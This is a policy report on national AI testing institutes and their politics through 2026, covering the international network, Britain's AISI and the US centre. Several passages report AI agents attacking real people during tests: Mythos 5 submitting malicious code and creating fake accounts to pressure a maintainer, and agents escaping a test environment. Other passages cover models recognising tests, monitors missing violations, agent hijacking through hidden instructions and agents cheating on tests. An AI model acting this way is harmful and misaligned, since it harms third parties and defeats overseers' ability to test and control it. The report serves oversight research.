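*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* goes further and calls the Network's coordination "increasingly nominal", on the grounds that the United States withdrew from joint testing. That is only partly right. The United States helped to lead the first exercise and is not on the published lists of participants in the second and third, but it remained a member and hosted the next major meeting.

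### What the members agree on

The Network met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. In February 2026 it published what its members agreed on, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Members said that evaluators should decide what a test is for before designing it. Evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check test records for mistakes, report each evaluation separately, give estimates of uncertainty, and state the main findings in language policymakers can follow. They should also consider whether a model behaves differently in other languages and cultures, which the second joint test had shown to matter.

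Most importantly, the members agreed that the effort a tester puts into getting a good performance out of a model should depend on the purpose of the test. For example, a model might solve 30 per cent of a set of hacking problems with one attempt at each, and 60 per cent with ten attempts and better tools. The first figure may describe what an ordinary user would see, and the second what a determined criminal could achieve. A company that published only the lower figure as evidence of safety would be breaking the members' rule.

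The members left five questions open:

- whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", an account of how the thing it measures could lead to harm;
- what to test first when money and time are short;
- which details to publish and which to keep secret;
- how flexible a standard report template should be;
- how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and other software, and not just the model.

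By July 2026 individual institutes had published papers on three of them. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except for details such as test questions on weapons or successful ways around safeguards. France's recommended starting with the decision that a test will inform and asking which results would change it. Singapore's discussed how to build realistic tests of complete systems. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents these as the institutes' own papers, so they do not necessarily reflect a common position.

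That month the members met again in Seoul and completed their first best-practice guidance for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, get a realistic performance from a model, and keep logs. They planned to focus on agents next. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in the same month, so the shared guidance was well behind the models that institutes and companies were already testing.

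### The new name

In San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) quotes a draft document that explained the change as a "re-focus" of priorities. The British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year.

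One reading is that the Network changed its mission. The American account supports this. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the aims of US participation as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence". It does not mention preventing catastrophic harm. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* emphasises public trust as a condition for adopting AI and gaining its economic benefits. The members' disagreement over risk models also supports this reading, because a network devoted to safety would probably want most of its tests to be connected to some possible harm.

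The other reading is that only the language changed. The Network was already working on measurement before December 2025, and its first joint test covered academic knowledge and invented facts, which are far from the most frightening risks. The same ten members stayed, and their next subject was agents, one of the most urgent in safety. A neutral name may also have kept the United States involved while its government disliked the word "safety".

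The second reading fits the Network's technical work better, but the first fits what its most powerful member wants from it. The difference could matter when members choose what to test next. A method for measuring uncertainty is equally useful for a customer service chatbot and a model that can help make a weapon, and the new name gives members no reason to prioritise testing the more dangerous model. Some members still want the Network to deal with serious dangers. Four months after the renaming, Japan's Cabinet Office proposed using it to share information about AI incidents abroad, including those that existing reporting channels miss.

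## The UK institute: from taskforce to AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million. Ministers modelled it on the taskforce that had bought the country's Covid vaccines. At first they wanted it to help Britain build and use large AI models as well as make them safe. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that June, and the taskforce soon concentrated on severe risks. It has since changed its name three times and moved once within government.

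| From | Name | Home in government | Leaders | Change in remit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Ian Hogarth, chair from June | Safe use of AI, and British capability in it |
| September 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | Same department | Hogarth | Risks from the most advanced models |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | Same department | Hogarth | A lasting body for testing and research |
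| February 2025 | AI Security Institute | Same department | Hogarth as chair, with Adam Beaumont as interim director by June 2026 | More work on crime and national security, none on bias |
| July 2026 | AI Security Institute | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, directors by November | No announced change |

### What changed besides the name

The institute already worked on security before the word entered its name in 2025. The government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, had put both safety and security in scope. The renaming came with two main changes. The announcement, reproduced in ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*, promised closer work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the wider national security community, and Peter Kyle decided to drop bias from the institute's work.

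Critics objected to both changes. One, quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, said the government risked leaving "a whole range of harms" unaddressed after promising to deal with them. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute was more worried about a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, because frontier models have security weaknesses that could themselves threaten national security.

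The critics were right about bias, but the new remit was wider than the name suggests. Kyle wrote in his letter to Parliament that dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, so loss of control remained part of the remit. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute still listed research on how AI could influence people's views and how society could cope with the spread of AI. That month it also published a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when a user asks.

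AISI moved to the centre of government after Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. On 24 July, the Cabinet Office announced in *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) that responsibility for AISI would pass to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines No. 10 with the main functions of the Cabinet Office. AISI's website still listed it under its old department at the end of November, but the Cabinet Office now announces AISI's appointments.

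The same office houses the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which has a similar name to the 2023 body but a different role. Its staff direct the government's whole AI strategy, including the use of AI in public services and its contribution to economic growth. Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports directly to Burnham, while Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it. AISI can now report its findings to the prime minister more directly, but its testers also share an office with the people responsible for expanding the use of AI. If a test result put a popular AI programme at risk, the same ministers would have to weigh the result against the programme.

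### Staff, pay and money

In its annual report for 2025–26, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted more than 100 technical staff at AISI and more than 30 models tested. Ordinary civil service salaries would attract few people whom OpenAI or Google DeepMind also wanted to hire, so AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, roughly half of it an allowance on top of normal pay. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also point to help from the Civil Service Commission, which regulates government hiring, with urgent and specialist recruitment.

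AISI's leadership has been less stable than its technical staff numbers. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, was AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the new taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. AISI changed its director in the same half-year, so two of its most senior posts turned over while it was dealing with a security incident and a dispute over access to models.

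AISI had £66 million a year in June 2026, along with priority access to national computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. The £1.5 billion is the value of machines shared with other researchers, not part of AISI's budget. In October, HM Treasury announced an extra £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), nearly two years' funding at the June rate. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), the Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. That announcement does not give AISI's share, and the £120 million and £500 million may overlap.

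The institute also pays for research elsewhere. By June it could offer more than £15 million in grants, including money from the fund it shares with Canada, for work on making advanced AI safer.

### How AISI tests a model

Before the institute tests an unreleased model, the developer agrees to provide access and the institute agrees to confidentiality. The government has signed broader memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but these are not legally binding.

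AISI's staff then choose what to measure, such as whether the model helps with cyber-attacks, how easily a user can get past its safeguards, whether it behaves as its developer intended, or how well it can do AI research by itself. For some tests they ask for a version with fewer safeguards. Its *Incident Report* describes cyber tests run with some safety filters off and a connection to the open internet.

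The tests usually run on Inspect, a program that AISI wrote and released free of charge in 2024. The main parts of an Inspect test are a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them, and a scoring rule. For a hacking test, the tasks might be 50 small computer networks, each containing a hidden password. The procedure might give the model a command line and 100 steps per network, and the scoring rule would award a point for each password found. A tester can switch to another model and leave the rest of the test unchanged, which makes comparisons fairer. The tester can also keep the same model and raise the limit to 1,000 steps to see how much the first result depended on the limit.

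Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect. In June 2026 AISI released parts of its surrounding software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like Inspect to become the testing industry's standard tool, because that would lower costs for new firms. But if a standard tool makes every tester's exercises look alike, a model may more easily detect that it is being tested.

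After a test, AISI tells the developer about any dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in the safeguards that it found, and recommends ways to reduce particular risks, according to Burges Salmon's *UK AI Security Institute research agenda published*. Publication is a separate decision and often comes after the model's release.

AISI can also help warn possible victims. In April 2026 it tested Mythos, a new Anthropic model, and found it substantially more capable at cyber-attack than earlier ones. About a week after Anthropic announced the model, ministers used the result in an *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), telling companies that attackers would soon need much less expertise. AISI's lack of power over developers matters less here, because the developer does not have to change anything for a warning to be useful. But AISI needs early access to the model so that businesses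 have time to repair their systems.

### The incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine cyber test. AISI had run one exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent had acted without permission against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

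AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no real-world harm. It published a report a week later. AISI detected the problem itself, whereas OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face from the victim. But that hour excludes the time before discovery, and AISI called the agents' activity "sustained", so its monitoring had missed the early stages.

In October AISI published a second account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which describes tighter isolation and monitoring and examines why the model behaved as it did. The research team, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, rebuilt the exercise as a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it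 said that an attack would harm real people. The team found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though less of it.

These results weaken a developer's case for dismissing an attack in a test because the model thought nobody was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers still treat such an attack as important evidence of misalignment, because the model may reach the same belief, on equally poor grounds, when it is working for a customer.

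The incident also raised a problem that AISI faces because it tests models rather than only writing guidance. To learn what a criminal could do with a model, AISI has to remove some of the protections that stop the model from doing it. The software maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted had not agreed to take part in a government experiment and gained nothing from it. A completely sealed test would be safer, but an imitation internet is expensive to build and may be less realistic.

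In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive, a separate public body, inspects laboratories that work with dangerous microbes. AISI has no equivalent inspector. It investigated its own failure, and the other main investigation was by Anthropic, whose model had carried out the attack. AISI published quickly and in detail, which helps outsiders judge the work, but it did so by choice, and British law imposes no general duty to report such incidents.

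Parliament offers some oversight, although AISI was slow to respond to it in the summer of 2026. In a letter that September, published by UK Parliament, a Commons committee complained that it had asked to meet the institute in July and had waited almost two months for an answer. AISI then proposed a date when members would be away. It gave evidence on 13 October, the same day as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)).

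### Seventeen days without new models

AISI was well regarded abroad in the spring of 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules that resembled the British approach in some ways. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, told the newspaper that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

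In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked Burnham about it in the Commons. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their reviews. This was the second time in a month for Anthropic, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

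AISI regained access after 17 days. On 12 October the Cabinet Office said AISI's scientists were testing the latest models, after work with the developers and the US government.

Seventeen days is a long delay when companies release models so often. If a developer allows three weeks between finishing a model and selling it, AISI would have four days left, enough to run automated tests but not to study an unexpected result. The episode also changed what AISI's supporters could claim for its voluntary system. They had argued that companies cooperate because it suits them, which may well be true, but in September a foreign government's wishes mattered more than any benefit from cooperating.

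### The letter of 29 November

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by AISI's two directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), is the institute's most serious public warning so far. Burnham asked them to publish it, and he quoted its conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The directors wrote that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", and said they were "highly uncertain" about this. They also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

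Their main concern was that companies increasingly use AI to build the next AI. The letter draws on AISI's tests and the developers' internal data, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog that summarised its figures. At OpenAI, a researcher now directs agents that do almost six eight-hour days of work for each day the researcher works, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic reports that AI leads 26 per cent of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. METR estimates that models are improving about twice as fast as a result.

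The two companies' figures measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable. An agent may also spend six days on work that a person would have known not to start. METR's estimate is more useful because it measures the effect on progress, but it too relies on internal data that few outsiders can check. Even so, all three point in the same direction, and the companies' figures rose severalfold within a year.

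The letter's figures on supervision are more worrying. About 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. An automatic monitor had flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity, and people had read about 50 of them. Reviewers could use 50 randomly chosen records to estimate how many alarms were false, but not to find out what the monitor had missed.

AISI also tested how well one model can supervise another. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 per cent of known rule violations when it checked another model's behaviour, and 51 per cent when it could also read that model's written reasoning. It may have missed more because it accepted the excuses it read there. AISI's work on the July incident found that Mythos 5 gave invalid justifications for what it did.

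Another result raises doubts about AISI's own testing method. GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85 per cent of test runs, although the testers had tried to disguise this. Its good behaviour in those runs is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave in real use. Bad behaviour is still useful evidence, as Järviniemi and colleagues argue, and so is a demonstrated skill, since a model cannot fake breaking into a network. AISI's tests are therefore still better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe.

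The figures give stronger support to the claim that supervision is already limited than to the forecast that capabilities will outpace it. The forecast also depends on how quickly supervision improves, which is hard to predict, and the directors were right to stress their uncertainty.

Burnham responded by creating an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. Cabinet committees can settle disputes between departments, and their decisions bind ministers. This one could, for example, decide whether to legislate when one minister wants to protect growth and another wants tighter controls. It has no authority over companies. Burnham also asked developers to be open about risks and offered them AISI's help with independent testing. He told AISI to publish proposals for new international standards, to support the AI agreement he wants from the G20 in 2027.

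### Should AISI have legal powers?

The main criticism of AISI is that it sees only what companies agree to show it and that nobody has to act on its findings. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee responded by suggesting a combination of measures, including specific laws against known risks and a general duty on AI developers to prevent harm.

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, wrote in a 2025 brief that ministers had also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing. By October 2025 the government sounded less interested. Asked in the House of Lords whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use".

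That approach works for a hospital's diagnostic software, which a health regulator can inspect like any other medical product, but it works badly for a model that only its developer uses so far. The attacks of July 2026 all happened during testing, before any point of use. The November letter adds to the problem because, as ai-monitor reports, companies use their strongest models internally for months before outsiders see them.

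Ministers have since become more willing to consider legislation. In October Narayan said "We will legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release a system they could not adequately control. The closest bill the government has is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make essential services such as hospitals and energy companies report serious attacks within 24 hours. It deals mainly with the organisations that AI might attack, and much less with those that build it. On 30 November Burnham's office announced an amendment that would commit the government to reviewing whether the bill should cover government services, but the amendment was not about loss of control. Neither it nor the government's October plans included a power for AISI to demand a model.

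Campaigners and members of Parliament want different things when they ask for "powers". ControlAI proposes a regulator that would license frontier developers and forbid certain capabilities, such as unauthorised self-copying. A narrower law could require developers to let AISI test their models but leave every release decision to the company. Putting AISI on a statutory footing might only give it a permanent legal existence and make it harder for a minister to close, without introducing licensing or mandatory testing.

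A right of access is the easiest of these to defend, because testing could continue even if a company no longer wanted to cooperate. The best argument against it is that companies may cooperate less well when forced. AISI currently gets models with some filters off and talks to the engineers who built them. A company under compulsion might provide only what the law required, and do so through its lawyers. A law could set a minimum and leave room for voluntary arrangements above it, but some companies would probably do no more than the minimum.

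British law would also bind Google DeepMind, which is based in London, more tightly than its American rivals, because Parliament could regulate how the company tests and uses models internally. A strict law might therefore give the one leading developer based in Britain a reason to move sensitive work abroad.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on early access. They want it to help set the standard for British testing firms, especially those that check AI used in critical infrastructure, and to do more research on ways to verify developers' claims. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff. These changes would make AISI harder for Washington or a developer to sideline, but they would not replace the early access that allowed ministers to warn businesses about Mythos.

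A power to stop a release would be much harder to use than a right of access. AISI's directors were willing to warn the prime minister while admitting they were highly uncertain. A company facing a ban on a product worth billions would challenge that evidence in court, and a judge would want to know how likely the harm was. Parliament would have to decide in advance how much uncertainty the law should tolerate, and whether the government must prove that a model is dangerous or the developer must prove that it is safe.

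## The US institute: from safety testing to standards and security

The Biden administration founded the American institute in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", and by November the institute was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies still use the old term.

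The centre has always been part of NIST, the federal standards agency, and has never had power over companies. Other parts of the American government do, and in June 2026 they used that power to take two of Anthropic's models off the market.

### Biden's order and the first agreements

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The Commerce Department announced the institute two days later. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists Elizabeth Kelly and Paul Christiano among the institute's early leaders.

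OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the institute in August 2024, promising it access to their major new models before and after release. Within four months the American and British institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and they later published the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not guarantee that the public would learn anything about the tests, and that they left out the other frontier developers.

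Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the companies' duty to report their tests, but the institute remained open.

### Old and new missions

In May 2024 the institute set itself the goals of advancing the science of AI safety, spreading good safety practice, and supporting other organisations working on safety. But in February 2025 Vice-President Vance criticised excessive caution about AI at the Paris summit, and in June Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Lutnick said that national security had been used as an excuse for censorship and regulation for too long.

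NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists the centre's current tasks without using the word "safety". The centre is to be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also compares American and foreign systems, looks for hidden backdoors in those of "adversaries", and opposes "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. The tasks appear to have changed little since June 2025, when SSTI, a non-profit that follows technology policy, recorded their wording.

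This mission creates a conflict of interest that the old one did not, because a body that promotes American AI abroad has a reason to avoid publishing bad news about it. The word "demonstrable" also makes it harder to justify work on dangers that nobody has yet observed. Before July 2026, an official could have used the word to exclude loss of control. OpenAI's agents have since demonstrated that risk by breaking into Hugging Face, but the list still does not mention loss of control.

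The centre's technical work changed much less than its mission. A March presentation by NIST (2026) described several projects that had begun under Biden. In one, the centre chairs a taskforce through which the NSA (the National Security Agency, which collects electronic intelligence), the energy and health agencies and others test models for national security risks. Another studies "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. For this project, the staff built an imitation office system with thousands of realistic files and published their first results in January 2025.

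They later automated the attacks. Their program tries many hidden instructions, keeps the ones that work best, varies them and tries again. It measures how much effort an attacker needs to hijack a model, which is more informative than testing against a fixed list of known attacks because real attackers adapt. According to the presentation, Chinese models were much more vulnerable than American ones. The centre also studied how agents cheat on tests and drafted guidelines for people who evaluate models.

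The centre's emphasis clearly shifted towards China. It published critical evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026, and tracking US-China competition is one of its five focus areas. But it also gained access to more American models. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Until that summer, the critics who expected the renaming to end the testing of frontier models were mostly wrong.

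### Ten million dollars or a hundred

The centre received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration asked Congress to raise the centre's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The extra money would pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats, analysis of Chinese models, and promotion of American AI abroad.

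The same request would cut NIST's overall funding by 28 per cent, from $1,184 million to $854 million, not counting projects that individual members of Congress had added. The centre would grow while NIST as a whole shrank, and it relies on NIST's other laboratories for help with standards.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsors a bill that would give the centre a basis in law and $20 million. When the House Science Committee considered the bill in June 2026, he proposed raising this to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know the right amount. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. In July, Obernolte told a House hearing that the centre would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year".

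| Annual budget | Source of the figure | Compared with $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Received in fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 | One-tenth |
| $20 million | Obernolte's bill | One-fifth |
| $28 million | The administration's request for fiscal 2027 | Just over a quarter |

Obernolte did not publish a costed plan to support his estimate of $100 million, but the figure is not extravagant. The Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), calculated that $10 million is about one-eighth of what Britain spends on its institute, which implies a British budget of around $80 million. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agreed at the hearing that the centre could use more money, chiefly to recruit experts who can earn much more in industry.

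The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) explains that the bill would authorise the funding, but Congress has to provide the money separately. In early November the centre's budget was still $10 million. The bill's text, published by the House Science Committee (2026), would also let the commerce secretary study whether to make the centre a separate agency and what further authority it should have.

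### Three directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. It reversed the decision within days, while he was still starting the job. Mitchell points out that Anthropic, Burns's most recent employer, was in a dispute with the Pentagon. The department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction.

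It appointed Chris Fall instead. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation (MeriTalk, *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*). Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*).

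Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, has been the centre's acting director since then. He had taken office as director of NIST only on 30 June and still runs that agency, whose budget is more than a hundred times the centre's. In July the department expected to name a permanent director for the centre within weeks, but had not done so by early November.

By then it was also unclear whom the centre answered to. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Britain moved its institute to the prime minister's office in the same year, but it announced the move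 and said which ministers were responsible. With an informal arrangement, outsiders cannot tell who has the right to change a report.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and the White House began work on a response. Trump postponed signing the resulting executive order in May, then signed it as Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before others received it. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and the final limit was 30.

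The full text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with four steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber-attacks, and set a threshold.
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, and a model that does is a "covered frontier model".
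3. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
4. The government and the developer choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer planned to give a model to power companies on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September, and ordinary customers might not get it until November.

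Participation is voluntary, and one clause bars using this part of the order to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service warns that the arrangement leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part or if 30 days is too short to find a problem.

The threshold also depends entirely on cyber capabilities. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not meet it, although CAISI is supposed to test for biological weapons risks too.

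CAISI itself does not appear in the order. Its parent, NIST, has a small part:

| Task | Who leads it | NIST's part |
|---|---|---|
| Design the classified tests and set the threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Gives advice |
| Decide whether a model is "covered" | The director of the NSA | None named |
| Design the framework for early access | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Gives advice |
| Run a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws | Treasury | None named |

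The May draft did not give the Commerce Department even an advisory role, which was added later. CAISI still runs its unclassified tests, but an intelligence agency now makes the decision that matters most to developers.

There are good reasons to involve the NSA. It employs some of the government's best hackers, and it can handle secrets, which matters because publishing a detailed test of cyber-attacks could help attackers. In a letter of 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, praised the NSA's expertise but wanted it to work alongside CAISI (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

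The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It suggests that government-funded research centres with security clearance, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, should check the tests, and that NIST should publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. This would take time and money, but it answers the usual argument for secrecy, because the tests could stay classified.

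### What the centre stopped publishing

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. In his letter, Budd cited reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing as far as possible, because outside researchers build on the results and companies use them to avoid insecure Chinese models.

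CAISI's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report. If there was an order, either it did not cover Chinese models or somebody made an exception.

The simpler explanation is that the instruction was aimed at findings about American models. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so CAISI could test it without an agreement with the developer, and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for publishing evaluations of Chinese models. Results on unreleased American models depend on confidential agreements and may reveal how a new model could help an attacker. This is an inference, because the administration has not published the instruction.

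The restriction may also have widened. In August, members of Congress asked why the centre had stopped releasing its reports, and in November the Associated Press wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research altogether. The GLM-5.2 assessment was still in the news section of the centre's page late that month.

Keeping an unreleased model's hacking skills secret is easy to defend for a few weeks while companies repair their systems, but harder once the model is on sale and criminals can test it themselves. If the centre publishes only on Chinese models, readers will learn very little about the faults of the models most Americans use.

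### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the administration had finalised its voluntary cyber tests. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reports that the official gave no details of what the tests would measure or how the government would report results. The White House invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to discuss the tests the next day.

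The administration did not publish the framework for early access either. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, listed unknowns including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question already mattered in practice, because the White House had reportedly asked in September for new models to be kept from Britain's institute. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

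The government could keep the order's tests classified and still publish the framework's timetable, its criteria for choosing trusted partners and its procedure for settling disputes. Without this information, a small developer cannot tell whether it should come forward, and Congress cannot check whether officials treat rival companies alike.

### Anthropic's models under export controls

Claude Fable 5 is the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic offered to the public. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department placed both models under export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. It told Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals (Kerry, 2026, *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*). Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, including Americans. Companies that sell access over the internet seldom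 know their customers' nationality, so a ban on foreign users can easily lead them to cut off everyone.

The administration cited national security. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after weeks of negotiations, and the models returned the next day.

Anthropic's poor relations with the government made the motive for the export controls hard to judge. The company had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had declared it a "supply chain risk". A reasonable observer could see the controls as a response to a dangerous model or as part of that dispute.

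OpenAI's next release weakens the second reading. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, although it had planned to open it to everyone. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, takes this delay as showing that Anthropic was not a special case. The delay shows that the administration would also hold back a company it was on good terms with, although OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a legal order after its own.

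OpenAI complied but said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

### Is this licensing?

Conner, of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, his fullest account, he argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that the government now sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it first and decides when the public may have it. After what happened to Anthropic, other companies had good reason to treat a government request as an instruction.

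Some critics on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written while GPT-5.6 was still awaiting release, says that the supposedly voluntary order had in practice made approval mandatory before models could be released.

The administration rejects this description. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases, that all testing is voluntary, and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as part of a policy of removing burdensome rules. But the same CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites two people familiar with the matter who said the government was now dictating who could have the latest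 models. One person said developers would need explicit government approval for the partners they chose. That month the White House had launched the order's clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle, and one source said it would decide which companies could use new models.

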